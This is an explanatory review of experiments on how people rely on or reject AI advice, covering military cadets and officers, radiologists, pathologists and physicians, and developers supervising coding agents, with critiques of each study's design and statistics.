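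Each story was also about a different device, so a group's opinion of pacemakers or cash machines could affect its apparent response to reliability. And people said whether a fictional character should trust a machine after a single episode. A cadet might be sensitive to reliability but think one failure is too little evidence to judge a machine by. Testing this would require an experiment with repeated successes and failures, like those at the simulated dairy plant.

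### Friend or enemy in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had people do a task themselves before offering them advice. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

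Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then identified ten more aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some of the features hidden. The first five of these were easier than the last five. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could keep or change the answer. In the remaining rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answers.

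Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst and whether its advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained.

The main measure was how often people switched answers after hearing the advice. Switching is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was right about half the time and a switch could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. Even a participant who trusted the adviser completely would have had no reason to switch when it agreed with their first answer.

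The task was also very hard for most people. They averaged 2.65 correct out of 5 in practice, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to an adviser, especially one that has supposedly been through extensive testing.

### A little knowledge about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding.

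The study measured knowledge with two quiz questions, one on what AI is and one on its main types. It measured familiarity by how much people had heard about or studied AI, and experience by whether they could program and had used AI applications. The table gives the estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
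| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curves rise and then fall, as predicted, but the right-hand end of the knowledge curve is based on only 25 of the about 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the chances of switching with a formula that allows one bend, so the large number of people in the middle can strongly influence the estimate for the few at the top. A plot of the raw switching rates also showed a similar rise and fall.

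The drop also doesn't show by itself that people who knew more about AI were better at judging when to rely on it. To show that, the researchers would need to compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. They report one relevant result, for the participants who did worst during practice. When an AI correctly contradicted them, their final accuracy was around 50% among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people accept good advice as well as resist bad advice. But the researchers didn't assign participants to learn about AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made.

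People who got every practice aircraft wrong also switched more often after AI advice, more than 25% of the time compared with 18% for people who got them all right. If practice scores are a fair guide to confidence, this fits the finding from the simulated dairy plant that people rely less on a machine when they are confident in themselves. People switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

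The description of the adviser had a smaller effect. Describing an AI as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 points. People switched more often for a well-tested human than for a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Descriptions made the most difference to people with an above-average opinion of AI. People with a low opinion of AI gave little weight to how well tested it was.

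The experiment sampled nine countries but provides limited evidence about differences between them. In their main analysis, Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country but did not compare switching rates between countries or test whether the curve for AI knowledge had the same shape in each. A pattern in the pooled data could therefore be strong in some countries and absent in others.

They also argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the military, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on a task like this. Horowitz and Kahn later tested that assumption with Samotin, of West Point.

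### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to West Point cadets in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
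|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI knowledge, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched for an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched for a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched for a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched for an adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The study's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the cadets still switched much less.

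The two groups had almost the same overall trust in AI but different reasons for it, which a single trust score would not have shown. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and see benefits in it, but also more likely to think it dangerous. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians agreed.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets had learned to base their confidence on evidence. It was sensible of the cadets to use what they had been told, but it could not have improved their decisions here, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of what they said about testing.

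The cadets switched their answers about half as often as civilians, whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. The difference may therefore have more to do with confidence in their own answers than with their beliefs about AI.

### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in the easier rounds with advice from an AI. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

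A second analysis gives much higher rates of following wrong advice, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The rates are higher mainly because it leaves out the trials with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The next table shows the effect of leaving out those trials, assuming that exactly half the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
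| Trials with wrong advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| Times people followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Times counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with correct advice | 89% | 90% |

The small remaining gaps, between 7.8% and 8.3% and between 18.0% and 18.2%, are unsurprising because the second analysis also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and beliefs about AI. The second analysis is the better guide to how often people follow an AI that is wrong. It also accounts for several answers coming from the same person, and the difference between the groups remains significant.

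The figures for algorithm aversion are a more serious problem, because it is hard to believe that cadets rejected 89% of correct advice. If they were right as often as they were in practice, correct advice would have matched their first answer about three-quarters of the time, and in those cases there would have been nothing to reject.

The explanation seems to be that Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. If a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as an enemy, the AI agrees and the cadet keeps the answer, this counts as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the published totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are close to what we would expect if they had included every trial with AI advice. Each participant had five easier rounds, and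 four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 such trials and 702 civilians about 1,560.

The near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are not good evidence that the groups were equally averse to algorithms. About half of all trials had correct advice, so any group that seldom switched would score just under 50%. A proper measure would use only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the first answer. Judging by practice accuracy, the cadets had perhaps 60 such trials and the civilians 380. The groups may have differed in either direction.

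The design also rewarded people for ignoring the adviser, which was right half the time on a question with two answers, no better than a coin flip. A cadet who identifies 77% of aircraft correctly alone would score 77% by ignoring the adviser and 50% by always following it. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the same cadet would score 13 points lower by ignoring it than by always following it. The experiment shows that cadets were harder to mislead than civilians, but not that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

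### Training or something else

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training is the most likely reason for the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets learn about AI and how to work with it, and West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), makes the causal claim much more firmly than the researchers' paper does. In the article, Horowitz says that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

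AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is a reason to doubt that AI education explains the result. Cadets scored much higher on AI background, but those scores made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet. The same was true of people's beliefs about AI. West Point may still teach useful habits that these questions did not measure, such as checking a recommendation against the evidence.

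The cadets were also better at the task. A person who can recognise the aircraft has good reason to ignore wrong advice, but the civilians were close to guessing. Adjusting for practice accuracy only partly corrects for this, because five practice rounds are a crude test. Someone who guesses has a nearly 20% chance of getting at least four right. Low scores may also reflect a lack of effort, and people who aren't trying may accept whatever advice appears on the screen.

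The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying the aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must come from the three extra years of exposure. People who have seen a chatbot make things up may also be quicker to doubt an AI, whether or not they are cadets.

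Kahn and colleagues matched the civilians to the cadets only on age and university education, though they call the two groups demographically similar. The civilians came from nine countries and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The analysis adjusts for sex but not for country. More than half of the cadets who received the email did not finish the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject, or in the bonus of 0.1% of the course's points.

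Even a perfect match would not make up for the lack of random assignment to West Point. Students chose to apply and the academy chose to admit them, so they may have been harder to mislead before they arrived. Researchers could test the effect of training simply by teaching half of a new class about AI in the first term and the other half in the second, and giving everyone the aircraft task between the two terms.

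### Soldiers with higher stakes and their own eyes

The West Point cadets knew that a wrong answer would hurt nobody. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments that came closer to a real decision to use force. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

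Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was larger when many civilians were likely to die and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

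The researchers call the preference for human officers algorithm aversion, but a lower approval rate doesn't show that participants rejected good advice. Their caution may have been appropriate if the system was more likely than the officers to be wrong, or if participants had reason to think so. The effect of detail is easier to interpret, because people who can examine the evidence for a strike have less need to ask who collected it. Similarly, students in the drone experiment accepted more routes from an automated planner when they could see the problem it was solving.

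The cadets switched about equally for an AI and a human, which seems to conflict with the Israeli result. The participants in the two studies differed in nationality and rank, and they made different kinds of decisions. The stakes may be the most important difference, since the Israeli participants preferred human sources most strongly when mistakes had the most serious consequences. Neither study varied both the stakes and the type of person, so neither shows which one explains the contrast. Shereshevsky also warns that the Israeli findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

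In another experiment, Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored an AI altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, holding a weapon or something harmless such as a camera. The cadets clicked to shoot if they saw hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, which could be right or wrong.

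Neither accurate nor inaccurate labels had a significant effect on whether cadets made the right choice. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves, and point out that they had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong. The warning alone may not explain the result, because Skitka's students received one too and still followed most of their aid's false directives. But those students were also tracking a target, while the Australian cadets only had to watch the person they might shoot.

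The cadets' own judgment was not always accurate. In one series of clips, the published model implies that they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, even with the clearer footage. An accurate label could have prevented many of those mistakes. Ignoring the labels protected the cadets from bad advice but also deprived them of good advice, a tradeoff the West Point percentages don't show.

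The Australian study is small, and its results are compatible with a moderate effect. Even its most precise analysis, of four, could have missed an effect in which accurate labels raised the odds of a correct choice by up to 50% compared with the average clip. The study also had no civilian group, so it does not show that students at an ordinary university would have paid more attention to the labels.

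### Senior officers judging a system on paper

Cadets are just starting their careers and are much younger than the people who decide which systems an army adopts. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. Nearly 100 of them gave usable answers in October 2023, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military.

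Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. Because the features varied independently, this method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate the effect of each one separately.

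| Change in the description | Average change in trust, on the 5-point scale |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.4 |

Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it contributed a lot to the mission. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had it too. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but average trust was almost the same under US regulation, so the officers may mainly have wanted some form of oversight.

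These effects on what officers say about a system are real, and an army that wants its leaders to approve of AI could learn from them. They are a weaker guide to what officers would do with one. The descriptions stated how many civilians had died, which no commander knows before a strike. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a machine will work as expected, but someone who gives a low score to a system described this way may be condemning the result more than doubting the machine.

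An officer in a real operations room would also have to judge the machine's precision from experience, under time pressure and perhaps with orders to use it. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Stated attitudes have also predicted behaviour poorly in other military samples. Questionnaire scores did not predict how much US Army aviators used automation, and beliefs about AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice in the West Point comparison.

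In November 2023, Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students across the United States to become officers. They trusted the described systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. West Point cadets, by contrast, had been more sceptical of AI's accuracy than civilians of their own age. The two studies asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat "the military" as one group.

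## Doctors of different experience using AI advice

Medicine is a good field for testing whether professional experience protects people from following wrong advice. Residents (doctors training in a speciality) and specialists with 20 years of experience can read the same scans, and a biopsy or later scan usually shows who was right. Novice and experienced F-16 pilots reported equal trust in Auto-GCAS, but trust ratings don't show who would follow the system when it is wrong.

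### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group of radiologists.

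| | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that this was surprising (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). Nobody read the mammograms without the advice, so it is hard to say how many of these mistakes it caused. If the 12 mammograms were difficult, the radiologists would have made some of the mistakes anyway.

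### Less trust or better judgement

Experts might resist wrong advice because they trust the aid less, or because they are better at spotting its errors. The figures in this invented example measure how often a doctor switches to the aid's answer when it contradicts the doctor's first answer.

| | Switches when the aid is right | Switches when the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | 80% |
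| Expert who trusts the aid less | 40% | 40% |
| Expert who recognises its mistakes | 80% | 40% |

An expert who distrusts the aid in general and one who doubts it only when it makes a mistake would look the same in an experiment that used only wrong advice, although the first loses half the benefit of the aid. To tell them apart, researchers need each doctor's answer without the aid, and enough advice, both right and wrong, that contradicts that answer. Trust ratings for each case would also help.

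Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided answers, but their results suggest that the very experienced radiologists were not just warier of the AI's advice. If they had been, they should also have rejected more of the right advice, unless they had reached the same answer themselves. Instead, they accepted slightly more of it than the others did. If every wrong rating is counted as acceptance of the AI's suggestion, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.8 for the very experienced radiologists, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and zero for the inexperienced. The very experienced radiologists were also somewhat less willing to accept advice overall, with a criterion of −0.5 against −0.8 for the inexperienced.

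Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, so they had little reason to overrule it. If reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, as it did in the simulated dairy plant, they would follow almost any advice the AI gave.

How people treat advice in general may matter more than their distrust of machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

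### Newer experiments with scans and slides

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

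| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless spots rated certainly clear, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Harmless spots rated certainly clear, with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Aneurysms found without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Aneurysms found with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Without the AI, the three groups were about equally sure that the harmless spots were clear. The AI's marks then significantly changed the inexperienced group's ratings, but not those of the other two groups. The difference seems to come more from how readers responded to the marks than from what they had seen for themselves. But a mark also prompts readers to look again, and an expert may learn more from a second look.

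The very experienced readers read the scans about 23% faster with the AI, so they did not simply ignore it. They missed only two of 36 aneurysms without it, too few to tell whether they rejected good advice. The inexperienced readers missed 11 without it, and the AI helped them find all of these.

Pathologists have also estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 trained experts for this. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a judgement that had been right. A common measure of how far people move towards advice is its weight:

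weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's first estimate. People with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. This supports the idea that experts give advice less weight, but the weight alone does not show whether they discount mainly bad advice.

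Early specialist training may make a large difference to how doctors respond to wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which wrong advice nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases. It hardly changed the accuracy of advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Even with correct advice, the early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases, though they chose the right treatment plan or next step for 92%. Their poor results with wrong advice therefore partly reflect a lack of skill.

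AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan experiment in which experience had a smaller benefit. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings (25 of 60), and the two most experienced followed 30.0% (18 of 60). That difference could easily be chance.

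The rate for all six radiologists fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

An aid can also mislead doctors by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the British breast screening programme. They read 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

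For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second. For the false alarms, they did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of cases instead of 21%.

These experienced readers therefore resisted wrong alerts but not missing ones, which is a problem of reliance rather than compliance. One likely reason is that readers can inspect and reject a mark, but a missed cancer has no mark. The AI also scored each mark for suspicion, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in one normal case, with marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it.

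The study had no inexperienced group, so we cannot tell whether experience reduced the harm. The results show that how well doctors resist the AI's false alarms is a poor guide to how well they cope when it misses a cancer.

### Physicians trained to use chatbots

Experience with a medical task is different from knowledge of AI, which doctors can gain in a short course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on chatbots, including how to evaluate the chatbots' answers critically.

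Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group of 22 received the original recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Original advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
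| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on each flawed case. Errors clearly still affected these physicians despite their training, but without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

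Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

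The traffic light showed physicians which advice to doubt, so it could improve their decisions without making them better at spotting errors themselves. It would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark information.

### Good advice that doctors did not use

Rejecting correct AI advice can reduce accuracy more than following wrong advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was right in 97.7% of cases, and its errors were natural ones rather than errors planted for the study. The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it, still six points below the AI alone.

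Every pathologist also read every case without the AI, so the published counts show what happened when the AI and a pathologist disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Readings | Ended with the AI's answer | Did not end with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, pathologist wrong alone | 797 | 473 (59%) | 324 (41%) |
| AI wrong, pathologist right alone | 34 | 12 (35%) | 22 (65%) |

The pathologists could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since their final answer matched the AI's more often when the AI was right. But they failed to use correct advice 324 times and made a new mistake by following wrong advice only 12 times. Failing to use correct advice lowered their accuracy by about six points, while the new mistakes lowered it by about 0.2.

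These are only approximate measures of switching, because a pathologist may change a diagnosis after four weeks for reasons unrelated to the AI. The 35% is especially uncertain because the AI's mistakes came from only 15 cases.

The senior pathologists do not seem to have ignored the AI more than the juniors did. The table averages the published results for the four seniors, who had more than five years of specialist experience, and the four juniors.

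| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy with AI | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| Share of errors removed | 48% | 51% |
| Points below the AI alone | 2.5 | 9.6 |

Senior pathologists gained fewer points mainly because they had fewer errors to correct. Both groups removed about half of their errors, and the juniors lost more accuracy by not following the AI. Guo and colleagues did not publish the switching counts by seniority, which would show whether senior pathologists were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

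An earlier US trial found an even smaller benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified attendings and 24 residents. The median score was 76% for those with access to a chatbot and 74% for those without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Some of that lost benefit may be due to doctors' lack of skill in using the chatbot, since a doctor who asks a poor question may never see the good answer.

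In Pakistan, by contrast, a trial with 60 physicians found a gain of 27.5 points (KAUST, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, 2026). All the Pakistani physicians had received training in AI (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*), so training differed along with country, and the contrast can't be assumed to come from nationality. The trial also doesn't show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. A fair comparison would give doctors in both countries the same training, cases and chatbot.

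### From planted errors to clinical work

Errors that researchers plant are a poor guide to how much harm an aid will do in clinical work, because the harm also depends on how often the aid is wrong. The estimates below apply the accuracy rates from Dratsch and colleagues to two different error rates, assuming that doctors would respond to each piece of advice in the same way.

| | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 2.3% of cases |
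|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy | 62% | 78% |
| Very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy | 71% | 81% |

The advantage of experience shrinks from about ten points to three. But doctors may respond differently when errors are rare. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions has less reason to check the next one, so could be more likely to miss each error. Laboratory experiments with many errors may therefore overstate the total harm while understating the chance that a doctor misses any given error.

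Real consequences could also make doctors either more or less likely to follow AI advice. Responsibility for a patient may make them check more carefully, and Dratsch suggests that feeling accountable can reduce automation bias. But two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alert for legal reasons even if they doubted it. They would then be complying without trusting the AI, and expertise would do little to prevent that.

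Results from real screening show the combined effect of good and bad AI advice. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists before and after the introduction of AI. The comparison covered 577,742 mammograms, according to the developer's page, *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*.

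The generalists' cancer detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' 4.76 with AI. The specialists' rate did not change significantly. The generalists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11, so specialisation may matter more than years in the profession.

However, part of the generalists' gain may have come from breast specialists, who could review mammograms that the generalists cleared but the AI flagged as suspicious. The gain therefore does not show that generalists used the advice better. The researchers also had no data on cancers that doctors missed, and could not tell whether anyone had trusted the AI too much when it marked nothing.

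A randomised trial in Sweden counted cancers that appeared between screenings. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). Screening with AI support was better overall, though automation bias may still have caused some mistakes.

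Good results in one programme do not guarantee them in another. Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that older computer-aided detection for mammograms became common in the United States before large studies failed to find the expected benefit. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and to note every disagreement. If hospitals matched those notes with the final diagnoses, researchers could measure how doctors of different experience respond to good and bad advice when the AI errs as often as it does in ordinary work.

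## Software developers supervising AI

Software developers who use coding agents delegate much of the work itself, whereas a radiologist reads an AI system's suggestion and then decides what to do. A coding agent is a language model with tools. It reads a project's files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, needs an answer or is stopped by the developer. Most published figures on how developers supervise these agents are about Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic.

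### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

With manual approval, the agent shows the developer each edit or command and waits for permission. Developers can also write rules that let certain commands through, or turn off the prompts. They can interrupt the agent while it works and read the code or run tests afterward.

A developer who does more of one may need less of another. In this invented example, an agent takes ten actions and one is a mistake.

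| Developer | Method | Actions approved | Interruptions | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads every prompt | 9 | 0 | A rejects it |
| B | Switches off the prompts and watches | 10 | 1 | B interrupts and corrects it |
| C | Switches off the prompts and reviews the result | 10 | 0 | C corrects it afterwards |
| D | Approves every prompt without reading | 10 | 0 | It stays in the code |

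A record of approvals and interruptions would show no difference between C, who is careful, and D, who is not.

Developers also supervise some decisions more closely than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it.

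### A system that keeps changing

The unreliable target finder in the three-country drone experiment was wrong 40% of the time throughout, so a student could in principle learn when to doubt it. This is harder for developers because a new model may replace the old one within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

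Two models can differ greatly in how much they help people with the same work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

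It is hard for developers to learn how often an agent makes mistakes before a new model replaces it. By a rough calculation, a developer would need to see nearly 400 tasks of one type to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. If a new model arrives every three months, that means more than six of those tasks every working day. A new model usually resembles the last one, so developers don't start from nothing, but what they remember about the old model's weak points may be out of date.

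Errors also vary by task, so a single level of trust in the agent would be too high for some work and too low for the rest. Developers seem to recognise this. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Lee and See would call this specificity, though developers may also avoid using AI on live systems because mistakes there do more harm.

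### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

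Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. As users gain experience, they move from A's method in the example to B's. If that is right, automatic approval rises partly because users supervise differently, and a researcher who treated the rise purely as a measure of trust would conclude that experienced users had become less watchful.

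Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of distrust. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, but this accounted for only 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

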